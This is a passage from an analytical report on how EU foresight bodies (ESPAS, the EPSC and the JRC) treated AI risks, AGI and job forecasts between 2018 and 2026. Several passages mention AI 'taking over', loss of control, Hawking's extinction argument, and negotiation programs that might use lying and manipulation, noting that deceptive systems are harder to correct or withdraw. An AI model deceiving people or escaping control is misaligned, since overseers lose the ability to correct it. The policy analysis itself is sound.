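The review goes further than the 2019 report in discussing hostile uses of AI. Gaub writes that several people, including the Pentagon's former chief software officer, were worried about hostile actors misusing it. She quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise the American government and feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". The commission also warned that the technology would not remain confined to superpowers or to science fiction, and that the US government was far from ready. Gaub judges that the same is true of EU countries.

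This is a warning about misuse from a respectable source, but it falls short of catastrophic misuse because the quotation does not describe what the weapons would do or how many people they might harm. Gaub could have drawn a more alarming conclusion from the point about superpowers, since a weapon that small groups can afford is harder to deter, but she returns to the contest between states. She expects relations among the United States, China and the EU to determine how AI develops, and hopes that European rule-making and American business can together "prevent Chinese dominance". Her source for the software officer's worries is a *Financial Times* article whose headline is about America losing the AI race to China.

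The section on surprises is candid. Gaub lists five subjects on which the 2019 report had missed something:

- the likelihood and extent of a pandemic;
- the potential for working from home;
- the scale of changes in city life, such as the growth of cycling;
- the way populists would exploit public health;
- the spread of jihadist terrorism within Africa.

In 2019 Gaub noted that the risk of pandemics was growing, but added in brackets that none had ever killed more than 6% of the world's population. Her 2021 review put the risk of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year. If *p* is the risk in one year, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives roughly 22% to 28% over ten years and 47% to 57% over twenty-five. On the scale used here, pandemics moved from named to assessed only after COVID-19 had killed millions of people.

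The review does not return to superintelligence, even to dismiss it, though that experience might have prompted a search for other dangers that the 2019 report had mentioned in passing. None of the weak signals Gaub lists concerns the growing abilities of AI. The list would have been an easy place to put advanced AI, since she warns that some of the entries will come to nothing. They include laboratory-grown meat, glowing bacteria for street lighting, a computer chip in a pig's brain, Facebook's Metaverse and a plan by the United Arab Emirates for a colony on Mars by 2117.

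Her job forecasts are somewhat more confident than before. Estimates of the share of people who would need to change jobs by 2030 ranged from 10% to 30%, but she expects more jobs to appear than vanish, with a net gain in Europe of up to 884,000. That figure comes from *The Future of Jobs is Green*, a Joint Research Centre report on the shift to a low-carbon economy, so it is poor evidence that AI and robots will create more work than they destroy.

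### How the job forecasts turned out

The forecasts are for 2030, so the record up to 2026 allows only a partial check. The expectation of gradual change held up fairly well at first. EU unemployment was about 6% in 2025, slightly lower than when the 2019 report appeared. That year, researchers at Yale University examined the whole American labour market and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

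Averages can hide losses in particular groups, however. Economists at Stanford University, who studied American payroll records, also in 2025, found that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had fared better. They could not rule out every other cause, but we would expect this pattern if companies used AI in place of beginners. Such displacement can go on for some time before it shows up as mass unemployment, because it affects people whom companies never hire.

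Gaub's forecast about which work was at risk has proved less accurate. Like the 2015 report, it pointed to repetitive work rather than the writing and programming that language models do best. Drivers were still at work almost everywhere. In the EPSC's table, McKinsey rates physical activities as the easiest to automate, and the OECD finds the highest risk in jobs that require little education. Language models largely reversed both patterns. Frey and Osborne were more accurate in one respect, since they included most office and administrative workers in the first wave.

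The World Economic Forum's respondents were close with 2025 for white-collar jobs. Their date of 2026 for driverless cars was much too early, judged by the original survey's threshold of 10% of all cars on American roads. The ESPAS timeline omits such thresholds, which makes its dates look easier to meet than they were.

Evidence from 2025 may also be a poor guide to the rest of the decade. By late 2026 the best AI systems could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most of the employment data from 2025 reflects the use of weaker systems.

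### The 2024 report

ESPAS returned to the subject after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday political issue. In *Global Trends to 2040*, Noonan, Drozd and colleagues (2024) covered ten policy areas and looked further ahead than any earlier ESPAS report. Their executive summary does not mention AI by name. In it, they describe faster adoption of new technologies, rivalry between states and difficulties with regulation, and ask how EU rules can encourage innovation while protecting people from harm.

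The body of the report is blunter, as passages quoted in *Future-Proofing Europe*, an analysis by the think tank ICFG, show. One passage describes "an extreme risk" of AI "taking over" and causing real catastrophes. The next sentence warns that malign actors could misuse new technologies. Another passage suggests that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, might be the biggest disruption since the EU was founded. The passage on AI taking over describes loss of control much more plainly than the 2019 clause did, and calling the risk extreme gives some idea of its severity. But the quoted sentences do not explain how AI would take over or how likely this is.

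The report also comes close to dating AGI when it predicts that generative AI could be "a peer in human collaboration" towards 2040. ICFG objects that AI might reach this level well before then, depending on what "peer" means, and that generative AI is only one part of a wider class of general-purpose systems. A RAND study of Europe and AGI (2025) later reached a similar view. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work, and considers 2030 to 2040 a plausible window, though it says that AGI could come earlier and that the timing is very uncertain. The two views are not independent, because ICFG, now called the Centre for Future Generations, published the study jointly with RAND. If they are right, AGI would arrive within the period that the 2024 report covers.

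## The EPSC's 2018 strategy note: survival in the opening, competitiveness in the advice

In March 2018 the EPSC published a strategy note called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines*. Its summary begins with a warning that AI could endanger the survival of humankind, stated more plainly than in any ESPAS report up to 2021. The note's advice is mainly about how Europe could compete with the United States and China.

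### How the EPSC presented the note

The note was political advice, published shortly before the Commission's first strategy on AI, which was due at the end of April. Delft Design for Values, an institute at Delft University of Technology, reported on 28 March that the note had just appeared (*The Age of AI*, 2018). The note's summary refers to "the late Stephen Hawking", who died on 14 March, so the EPSC must have been working on the opening until shortly before publication.

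The EPSC also held a high-level policy hearing in connection with the note. One participant was Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist on the Delft institute's board. She studies how to make AI systems respect human values and how to keep people accountable for them, and a few months later she joined the expert group that wrote the Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. Her attendance does not show that she agreed with the text or that she raised the danger of losing control of AI, though someone with her background could easily have raised it.

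The announcement from Delft Design for Values quotes the EPSC's own description of the note, which is much milder than the summary. The EPSC warns of AI's "likely destabilising effects on some aspects of economic and social life" and promises to focus on how Europe can sharpen its competitive edge. The description does not mention totalitarianism, war or human survival, and it fits the summary's advice better than the summary's own opening does.

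### What Hawking was afraid of

The summary, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with Hawking's remark that AI could be "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation. Or the worst." The EPSC then says that AI may help with climate change, poverty and disease if people deploy it wisely. It adds that AI used "in bad faith" can lead to totalitarianism and war and, according to Hawking, endanger the survival of humankind.

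In both of the EPSC's futures, the outcome depends on the people who use AI, who act wisely in one and in bad faith in the other. Neither covers people who act in good faith but unwisely, such as a well-meaning company that loses control of its system. The EPSC warns of totalitarianism and war in its own name but attributes the claim about survival to Hawking, so it benefits from his authority without having to defend what he said.

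Hawking made the remark in November 2017, in a video address to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He mentioned misuses of AI there, including powerful autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many, which are close to the war and totalitarianism that the EPSC mentions. But immediately after the words that the EPSC quotes, he raised the possibility that AI itself could do the harm, saying that we cannot know whether it will help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us.

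In a BBC interview in December 2014, he had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it might redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. In a Reddit Q&A in 2015, he said that the real risk was competence rather than malice. Engineers on a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without having anything against ants, and he said a superintelligent machine whose goals differed from ours might treat us similarly.

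Hawking feared both misuse and loss of control, but his best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction does not require anyone to act in bad faith. The EPSC repeated his conclusion but gave a different cause. The difference matters for policy because a government worried about misuse can restrict access to AI and punish those who abuse it. If it fears loss of control, it also has to worry about responsible developers, and might need to test their systems before release or stop them from building some systems.

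The summary names catastrophic misuse, since a threat to human survival is large enough to meet the definition, but does not explain it. The EPSC writes of a "downward spiral" without describing who would use AI, what they would do with it, or how totalitarianism and war would follow. The summary does not mention loss of control, AGI, superintelligence, autonomous weapons or surveillance, and it gives no dates. These grades apply to the summary, whose few paragraphs leave little room for detail.

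### Whether the advice answers the danger

The summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles has four lines of advice.

| Line of advice | Main measures | Connection with the danger in the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Build the environment | More computing power, better algorithms, more data, investment in skills, "appropriate safeguards" | Unclear, because the safeguards are unspecified |
| Identify Europe's competitive advantage | Turn high privacy standards into an economic strength | Privacy limits what a government can learn about its citizens |
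| Strengthen the talent base | Retraining, more AI specialists, social safety nets | Very little |
| Promote a human-centric approach | Quality standards, monitoring of AI's social effects, updated competition policy | It deals with concentrations of power |

The first line would make Europe's AI more powerful, which could help or harm depending on who used it. The third is about unemployment and a shortage of specialists, and recommends moving workers towards "interactive, cognitive and non-routine occupations". Like Gaub's advice on retraining, this makes sense only if AI remains narrow.

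A regime that wants to use AI to police its population needs data on what people do, whom they meet and what they write, so a law that limits the collection of such data also makes tyranny harder. But the EPSC defends privacy on economic grounds. It concedes that Europe's practice of collecting as little data as possible may look like a disadvantage against China, but argues that in the long run digital prosperity will have to go together with citizens' well-being. If this were wrong, the economic argument would favour weaker privacy, even if that increased the risk of tyranny. European privacy law would also do little for people living under a repressive government elsewhere.

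The fourth line comes closest to an answer. The EPSC worries that AI will magnify inequalities and "power asymmetries", and totalitarianism is an extreme case of unequal power. However, its remedies are better suited to restraining companies than governments. Competition policy, which can stop companies from abusing market dominance, cannot stop an army from building weapons or a police force from watching dissidents. Continuous monitoring might reveal that a country was sliding towards tyranny, but would not by itself prevent it.

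Before turning to the four lines, the EPSC recommends that Europe use its values to build global norms for the ethical development of AI. Such norms could be a safeguard, since no country can prevent an AI arms race alone. But the summary does not specify what the norms would forbid or what to do about governments that ignore them.

More specific proposals were available. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and the EPSC could have recommended a common European position on a ban. In 2016 the Commission itself had proposed tighter export controls on surveillance technology that foreign governments might use for repression. These measures would have been aimed at the dangers of war and totalitarianism mentioned in the note's opening.

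Competitiveness is arguably a form of protection, because countries that only buy a technology usually have less influence over its rules than countries that make it. A Europe without a strong AI industry might have to accept rules written in Washington or Beijing. The EPSC may have had this in mind when it recommended both rapid deployment and global norms. But the EPSC also describes AI as a "heated race" between the United States and China, and a third competitor could make that race more dangerous by giving everyone another reason to hurry. The summary does not discuss this trade-off.

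The general call for norms is too loosely connected to catastrophic misuse to count as acting on it, so the grade for that danger remains "named".

### The Commission's strategy of April 2018

On 25 April 2018, about a month after the note, the European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, as a Communication, a policy paper that sets out plans but is not a law. Like the EPSC's summary, it attributes the rise of AI to computing power, algorithms and data, argues that European values can give Europe a "competitive edge", calls for a "human-centric" approach, and presents the United States and China as the main rivals.

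This is weak evidence that the EPSC influenced the strategy. Many people writing about AI in 2018 gave the same three reasons for its progress. The strategy's structure was also public by 22 March, when Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) reported that it would have three main areas of work, including Europe's technological and industrial capacity, and ethical and legal issues. The EPSC may have shared drafts with the officials writing the strategy, so the dates do not rule out influence. But the officials could just as well have influenced the EPSC, or both could have borrowed from the same sources.

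The European Commission did not take up the note's warning about survival. Its only proven use of the note is a footnote to its observation that countries have approached AI in ways that reflect their own political, economic, cultural and social systems. In an argument about regulation, a separate footnote links to another EPSC strategy note, on the "innovation principle", which is meant to ensure that new EU rules do not hold back innovation.

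The European Commission's strategy opens by saying that AI "is not science fiction" and gives virtual assistants, self-driving cars and song recommendations as examples. It says "the stakes could not be higher", but then turns immediately to "fierce global competition". Private investment in AI in 2016 was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission planned to raise its own spending on AI research and innovation by around 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. It wanted total public and private investment to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

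The strategy does cover risks. The European Commission accepts that people can use AI for "malicious ends" such as crime and attacks, but gives no examples on a catastrophic scale. It mentions that international organisations have begun to discuss military AI, without saying what they should decide. It also notes that advanced robots may act in ways nobody foresaw when they were first put into use. This passage comes closest to describing loss of control, but the Commission treats the problem as a reason to review the rules on safety and on who must compensate victims. Compensation is a sensible remedy for a faulty delivery robot, but it would be of little use after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

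None of the four possibilities appears in the strategy, but two of the documents that the European Commission cites discuss them. One is the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which says that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Hawking had spoken hopefully about Parliament's work on robotics in his Lisbon address. The other is the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others and which Hawking endorsed. The principles call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. The Commission named them as an example of the efforts that would inspire its ethics guidelines. Its officials therefore had access to these ideas, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why the strategy omits them.

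The European Commission also promised to measure what AI systems can do and to develop an AI index, because it thought too much of the debate rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". Such measurements could give early warning of AGI if they covered a wide enough range of abilities, but the stated aims were only to inform policy and give the public a realistic idea of the technology.

### The Servoz study: AGI defined and set aside

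The EPSC's other long text on AI, *The Future of Work?* (Servoz, 2019), examined how AI, robots and automation would change jobs in Europe. President Juncker commissioned it from Michel Servoz, who had been the Commission's most senior official for employment. The study followed more than a year of reflection and extensive consultation, according to a notice, also titled *The Future of Work?*, from the Lisbon Council, the Brussels think tank that hosted its presentation.

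It is less clear whether the study represents the EPSC's views, so it is safest to treat it as the work of a senior adviser whom the EPSC hosted. Servoz thanks the EPSC for its help and for "a base to work from", and a disclaimer makes him solely responsible for the views. SwissCore's *EPSC study*, a news item from Switzerland's research office in Brussels, does attribute the study to the centre, and the European Policy Centre, an independent think tank, listed Servoz as an EPSC adviser when he spoke at one of its events.

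The study's epigraph is "Don't panic", from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In the second chapter Servoz defines general AI as a machine that can think everything a human mind can, or convincingly simulate it, and that may surpass the human mind. He writes "when it is reached" rather than "if", and expects general AI to be far more disruptive than narrow AI, with consequences that nobody can foresee. He adds that people often call general AI the "singularity", though that term more commonly refers to a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that prediction becomes impossible. He then limits the study to narrow AI because he considers general AI too speculative.

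Servoz names and defines AGI but does not explain how it might come about or estimate when. He barely mentions superintelligence, remarking only that general AI might surpass human abilities. Saying so little about either is defensible in a study of employment, because there is no data on the effects of a technology that does not exist. He is also right that companies in 2019 were introducing narrow systems, and that much of the panic about jobs came from imagining something more general.

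The difficulty is that his conclusions reach further than this scope allows. Servoz writes that "in the longer term, fears of massive displacement of workers are unfounded", because new jobs will appear. His evidence is historical:

- Printing replaced scribes but created a huge number of other jobs.
- The personal computer has led to a net gain of 15.8 million jobs in the United States since 1980, by McKinsey's estimate.
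- The internet destroyed 500,000 jobs in France over 15 years and created 1.2 million.
- The German car industry employed 100,000 more people in 2016 than 20 years earlier, despite its many robots.

Servoz describes two effects of automation. The displacement effect pushes people out of some tasks, while the productivity effect increases demand for labour by making production more efficient. In his examples, the productivity effect was larger. But AGI, unlike the printing press, might be able to do the new jobs it creates. Like Gaub's optimism about jobs, Servoz's reassurance holds only if AI remains narrow, a condition he does not state.

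Elsewhere Servoz is less certain. He thinks a gradual transition, in which AI helps workers and people still make the decisions, is more likely in the short term. He also finds a second scenario credible for the medium term, in which machines make more accurate and fairer decisions than people and begin to replace them. Radiologists might lose their standing, while nurses, who deal with patients in person, become more important and perhaps better paid. He sees "unmistakable signs of creativity" in an unexpected move by AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, and notes that people had thought creative jobs were immune to automation. He also grants that those who expect work to disappear eventually have "some scientific underpinning". On its web page about the study, the European Commission describes AI as "in a different league" from earlier automation. This suggests that the long-term fears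 deserved a more careful answer than "unfounded".

None of the study's 20 recommendations concerns general AI. They include computer science lessons in secondary schools, mid-career education, AI research hubs and a personal account that would carry social protection from one job to the next. Servoz also proposes an EU AI Systemic Risk Board, which would monitor discrimination, bias and exclusion rather than catastrophes. His last recommendation is for international talks or a coalition of countries to ensure that AI respects social values. These could also have covered much larger dangers, but he does not propose that.

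Servoz treats public fear mainly as an obstacle. He writes that a "strong psychological element of fear" could derail the adoption of AI in Europe, and that its absence in China could have strategic economic implications. His remedies are safer and more reliable systems, clearer explanations and better legal protection for consumers. These could help with the systems of 2019, but they don't address what Europe should do if some of the fears about more capable AI are justified.

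## How the JRC measured AI progress and generality

Between 2018 and 2022, JRC researchers tried to measure how ready various AI technologies were for use and how general they were becoming. One of their studies anticipated AI's effect on work better than the ESPAS reports did. But the researchers set AGI aside as too vague to evaluate, and they did not measure large-scale harm.

### AI Watch and HUMAINT

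Much of this work came from AI Watch, a monitoring service launched in December 2018, eight months after the Commission's AI strategy promised better measurement. The JRC ran it with the Commission's department for digital policy. AI Watch followed research, industry, national policies and the uptake of AI in Europe, so the technology's capabilities were only one of its subjects.

HUMAINT, a JRC research project on human behaviour and machine intelligence, studied how AI affects people's abilities and decisions. One early study examined whether software that predicts reoffending by young people in Catalonia is fair to different groups. Emilia Gómez, who led the project, also co-wrote the JRC's two main studies on measuring AI.

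### Nine levels of readiness

*Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) examined which AI technologies were ready for use outside the laboratory. It used a scale that NASA had developed for space technology and the Commission had adapted for research funding.

| Level | What has happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Laboratory |
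| 2 | They have thought of an application | Laboratory |
| 3 | Experiments show that the idea can work | Laboratory |
| 4 | The basic parts work together | Laboratory |
| 5 | The parts work under realistic conditions | Simulation |
| 6 | A prototype works under realistic conditions | Simulation |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | Real use |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests and regulators approve it | Real use |
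| 9 | The system has proved itself in operation | Real use |

A technology at level 9 can still fail commercially, because it costs too much or because people dislike it.

### Why the authors added generality

Robots that vacuum floors were already in many homes by 2020, which put them at readiness level 9. Robots that handle household objects, for instance to fold laundry, were at level 3, and a robot that could do many different chores was at level 1. No single level could describe all "cleaning robots", so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added a second dimension, generality, the range of tasks and conditions a technology can handle. *RAIL* (2026), a method for grading AI projects, builds on the same idea.

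The authors' charts plot generality from left to right and readiness from bottom to top. Each level of generality is meant to include everything to its left, so readiness usually falls towards the right. A steep drop suggests that the next level needs fundamental research, while a flatter line suggests that the main ideas already exist. The top right corner is for technology that is both general and in everyday use, which the authors consider the only kind that can really transform society.

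They placed each point according to the best system in 2020, because competitors copy digital technology quickly. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear. Sixteen specialists then reviewed the results. The authors call this panel independent, but ten of its members were at the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo works, and four were at the Commission. They acknowledge that a wider group would have made the estimates more robust.

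The paper also warned that EU funding can discourage generality. If a call for proposals demands a high readiness level, researchers may be tempted to solve an easy version of the problem in one carefully chosen field.

### An example: machine translation

For machine translation, the authors used a set of categories from a 1992 textbook.

| Level of generality | What the system does | Readiness in 2020 |
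|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a human translator | 9 |
| 2 | Translates with human editing before, during or after | 9 |
| 3 | Produces a low-quality translation without human help | 9 |
| 4 | Produces a high-quality translation without help, on restricted subjects | 1–3 |
| 5 | Produces a high-quality translation without help, on any subject | 1 |

The authors rated the third level at 9 because Google Translate and DeepL were good enough for readers who only needed the general meaning. The sharp drop after that level suggests that high-quality translation would take fundamental research. The authors called the fifth level a "utopia" in the short or medium term, and gave literature, with its humour and metaphors, as the most obvious difficulty.

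This scale mixes generality with other qualities. The first three levels differ mainly in how much of the work a person does, and the fourth differs from the third mainly in quality. Only the step from the fourth to the fifth clearly increases generality, as the authors more or less admit. Their chart for driverless cars has a similar weakness, because it uses the standard levels of driving automation, which depend on how attentive the driver must be.

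### Whether the far end of the scale is AGI

Each technology has its own scale, so the far right of a chart does not usually represent AGI. A perfect face recognition system could identify anyone in poor light and still be unable to do anything else. Even if all twelve technologies in the report reached the top right corners of their charts, the result might be twelve separate systems, each excellent only in its own area.

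However, a few of the most general levels describe abilities that AGI would probably need. The most general expert systems, programs that reason from stored knowledge, would need broad knowledge, common sense and some awareness of what they do not know. The authors put these at readiness level 1, programs that can learn tasks in any field from a few demonstrations at level 2, and virtual assistants that can discuss any topic at levels 1 to 3.

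They were sceptical about AGI. They warned that researchers who aim for too much generality may pursue "some vague understanding" of it, or "human-level machine intelligence", which in their view nobody can properly evaluate. A footnote nevertheless links the top right-hand corner to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and gives high-level machine intelligence as a possible example.

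The authors do not say when AGI might arrive. The abstract of the journal version, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, lists the "depth, breadth and timelines" of AI's transformation among the main unanswered questions. AGI therefore gets the grade "named", although the authors do use readiness levels to assess some of the abilities it would need. The 2020 report does not discuss superintelligence.

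AGI is hard to evaluate because definitions vary, but researchers at Google DeepMind later proposed a scale that includes it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their levels, which combine generality with performance. A "competent" general system would match the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one would exceed everyone. People can still argue about which tasks to include, but they can test a system against these thresholds.

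AI Watch also published *Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which describes the field's "winters" of decline and "springs" of growth. According to AI Watch's summary, it ends with AI's uncertain future. This is reasonable for a field whose booms have often ended in disappointment, but the summary does not mention AGI or suggest what might lead to it.

The JRC updated its readiness levels shortly before ChatGPT's release. In *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) added four technologies, including massive multimodal models, which combine data such as text and images. They still concluded that high readiness was "out of reach" for more general capabilities.

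### Linking jobs to AI research

The JRC's other main study, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), compared different kinds of AI on a common scale. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues described jobs and AI research in terms of the same 14 cognitive abilities, including visual processing, planning, communication and awareness of one's own limits. They compiled the list from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, including earlier lists of the competences AGI would need.

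The researchers used worker surveys and an American database to estimate how much each of 119 occupations involves each of 59 tasks, such as writing letters or lifting people. They also collected 328 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Six researchers judged which abilities each task requires, discussed their answers and then repeated the exercise. A link between a task and an ability counted if at least two of the six made it. A group of AI specialists linked the benchmarks to the abilities.

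An occupation's exposure to AI is then

*E* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₄*a*₁₄,

where *w* is an ability's share of what the occupation requires and *a* is the same ability's share of AI research. Suppose that comprehension receives 20% of AI research and physical manipulation receives 5%. A job that is 60% comprehension and 40% manipulation would score 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the job's two shares were the other way round, it would score 0.11.

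Using shares also lowers the scores of jobs that combine many abilities. A surgeon and a person who checks online images for offensive content both rely on sight, but the surgeon also needs skilled movement, so progress in computer vision alone would affect the surgeon less.

Electrotechnology engineers were the most exposed. After them came database and network professionals, software developers, other engineers, and mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians. Doctors were at about the 71st percentile, and drivers of heavy trucks and buses at about the 23rd. Most of the exposure came from abilities used to deal with ideas, such as comprehension.

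This ranking has held up better than Gaub's 2019 forecast, which focused on repetitive work. The ranking put software developers near the top before language models changed their work. Tolan and colleagues thought AI was more likely to assist exposed workers than to take their jobs.

The data behind the ranking were weaker than its results suggest. To estimate how much research each benchmark attracted, the authors counted the documents that mentioned it in an archive of AI news and papers. The board game Go averaged about 17% of the total over a decade, with almost no trend, although the Go program AlphaGo became famous only in 2016. DRIVE, a small collection of retinal images, scored higher than ImageNet, one of the best-known benchmarks in the field. The search probably also picked up ordinary uses of the words "go" and "drive". The authors found a correlation of only 0.43 between their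 counts and Google search data, though it rose to 0.68 when they left out benchmarks that hardly anyone had searched for.

The study mentions surveys that asked experts when AI would reach human level, but gives no estimate of its own, so AGI again gets the grade "named". The authors considered future progress "simply impossible to predict", though they noted the rise of very large language models and evidence that AI might keep improving as developers used more computing power. Many people who expected AGI relied on this evidence, but Tolan and colleagues discussed it only in connection with jobs.

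### Research on AI safety

At least one JRC scientist also worked on AI safety. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo wrote *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) with three researchers from Cambridge. They examined how research on safety problems, such as whether people can interrupt a system, was spread across different kinds of AI. They concluded that safety research was not doing enough to anticipate future systems.

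This conference paper shows what one JRC scientist knew, but it was not a JRC publication or the JRC's advice to policymakers. The readiness report lists it as a reference but does not repeat its warning. In the JRC's own publications, "AI safety" could mean something much closer to product safety. For example, one summary on AI Watch's website describes safety and cybersecurity as key to securing the benefits of automated driving.

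### The 2020 judgements compared with AI in 2026

The readiness levels described the technology of 2020, so later progress does not make them wrong, but it shows whether the charts were a good guide to where progress would come from.

| Technology at its most general level | Readiness in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems with broad knowledge and common sense | 1 | Language models answer questions on most subjects, with some errors |
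| Programs that learn tasks in any field from a few examples | 2 | Language models do this for many tasks involving text and software |
| Virtual assistants for any topic | 1–3 | Open-ended conversation is routine |
| High-quality translation on any subject | 1 | Often good, but weaker for literature and less common languages |
| Cars that never need human attention | 1–3 | Driverless taxis operate in limited areas |
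| Robots for general housework | 1 | Companies are testing them, but few homes have one |

The JRC researchers considered flatter curves more promising than steep ones. Two technologies with very steep curves, expert systems and programs that learn from demonstrations, have since advanced a great deal, while driverless cars, which had a flatter curve, have taken longer. The main reason is that one kind of system, the language model, improved performance in several areas at once. Separate charts for each technology were poorly suited to predicting this.

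The authors were also too cautious about programming. They wrote that a program able to learn tasks in any field would transform programmers' work, but did not expect it to be ready soon, partly because they thought it might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge. By 2026, language models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The authors were more accurate about virtual assistants, since they thought heavy investment might quickly raise the readiness of the most general kind.

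METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

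A horizon of 27 hours does not imply readiness in the JRC's sense, because the model fails at half the tasks of that length. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered using benchmarks to assign readiness levels, they suggested a success rate of around 99%. A system that gets 70% of faces right might fail on nearly every dark or blurred picture, making it useless to anyone who needs it for those. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so a long horizon on them does not prove that a model can run a school or care for a patient.

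The two methods would be more informative together, because the JRC's emphasis on generality helps to show which fields to test and METR's repeated measurements show how fast AI capabilities are changing. If the same model's time horizon grew in law, medicine, science and management as well as in software, and it also became more reliable, this would be strong evidence that AGI was close.

### Why readiness reveals little about harm

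None of these measurements would show whether a system was dangerous. A system that helped a government keep power permanently could score highly for both readiness and generality. The 2020 report includes regulators' approval in readiness, so it counts European restrictions on facial recognition in public places as an obstacle. The authors note that some surveillance systems had nevertheless reached level 9 in "less privacy-concerned countries such as China", and cite a product used in the Shanghai metro.

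The chart for negotiation programs has a similar limitation. At the most general level, the authors expected programs to benefit from persuasion, alliances, "lying, manipulation" and other strategies. They estimated readiness at 1 to 3 and presented the rest as a research challenge. For someone worried about loss of control, a rise on this chart would be a warning, since a system that can deceive people is harder to correct.

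The authors write that if widespread use reveals a safety problem, the system must be withdrawn and its readiness reconsidered. This is sensible for a product such as a vacuum cleaner, but it assumes that people can still withdraw the system, which they could not do if they had lost control of it. The other costs they mention include environmental damage, loss of privacy and the decline of human skills, but the report does not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The 2022 edition added a section on issues and risks, but the only dangers mentioned in its executive summary are those of focusing too much on readiness.

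Readiness levels could also give a false sense of how much time is left, because catastrophic misuse does not require many users. The authors argue that a technology cannot transform society before it reaches level 9, since too few people use it until then. But a group that wanted to design a pathogen would need only one system that worked well enough, which might be a prototype at level 6 or 7.

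## JRC horizon scanning and scenarios: did they include extreme AI outcomes?

The JRC also searched the scientific literature for weak signals and built scenarios of how Europe might be governed. Both methods are better suited to anticipating surprises than charts of AI progress. The weak-signal reports from 2019 to 2022 do not list AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and the scenario closest to these subjects concerned the power of digital companies. In 2024, however, a JRC study rated "loss of power by humans" as a possible threat to humanity's existence.

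### How the JRC searches for weak signals

In 2018 the JRC began to develop an automated search for new technologies, to complement its workshops and expert panels. The search relies on the assumption that the number of scientific papers about a technology rises suddenly while the technology is still young. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, give the fullest account of the method, which has six steps:

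1. Software reads the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million recent publications in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature. It compiles a dictionary of almost 7.9 million terms.
2. It searches for each term in publications going back to 1996, which produces one set of papers per term.
3. It ranks the sets by "activeness", the share of their papers that are recent.
4. Filters remove sets of fewer than five papers, spelling mistakes, and sets whose papers have little in common.
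5. Staff rebuild each promising set with a better search, add patents and EU research grants, and discard old ideas that have merely acquired a new name.
6. Specialists pick out the topics that matter most in their field.

For the three most recent years of the 2021 search, activeness is

*A* = *n*(2019–2021) / *n*(1996–2021),

where *n* is the number of papers from the years in brackets. Suppose that a topic has 100 papers, 90 of them recent. Its activeness is 90%. Another topic has 1,000 papers, 400 of them recent, so it scores only 40%, although researchers have lately written more than four times as much about it. The measure rewards novelty, whether or not the topic is important.

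The software judges whether papers belong together by turning each one into a list of numbers based on its vocabulary and comparing the lists. Two papers count as similar if they score above 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a paper similar to fewer than ten others in its set counts as an outlier. Taken literally, this test is much stricter than the minimum of five papers. A very small literature could meet that minimum and still fail the outlier test, because each paper in a set of five has only four others to resemble.

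The specialists in the last step could overrule the statistics. Staff at the European Medicines Agency, who advised on medicine and biotechnology, considered data on how medicines work outside clinical trials very important. Eulaerts and colleagues kept that topic on the list even though they describe the signal as "actually strong". They credit no comparable group of specialists in AI, so a danger from AI that scored badly may have had nobody to argue for including it.

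### What the searches found about AI

*Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019) contains the first list. Later editions covered 2020 (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021) and 2024 (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025).

| Edition | Weak signals | Examples concerning AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 256 | Ten entries on neural networks, algorithmic fairness, algorithmic journalism |
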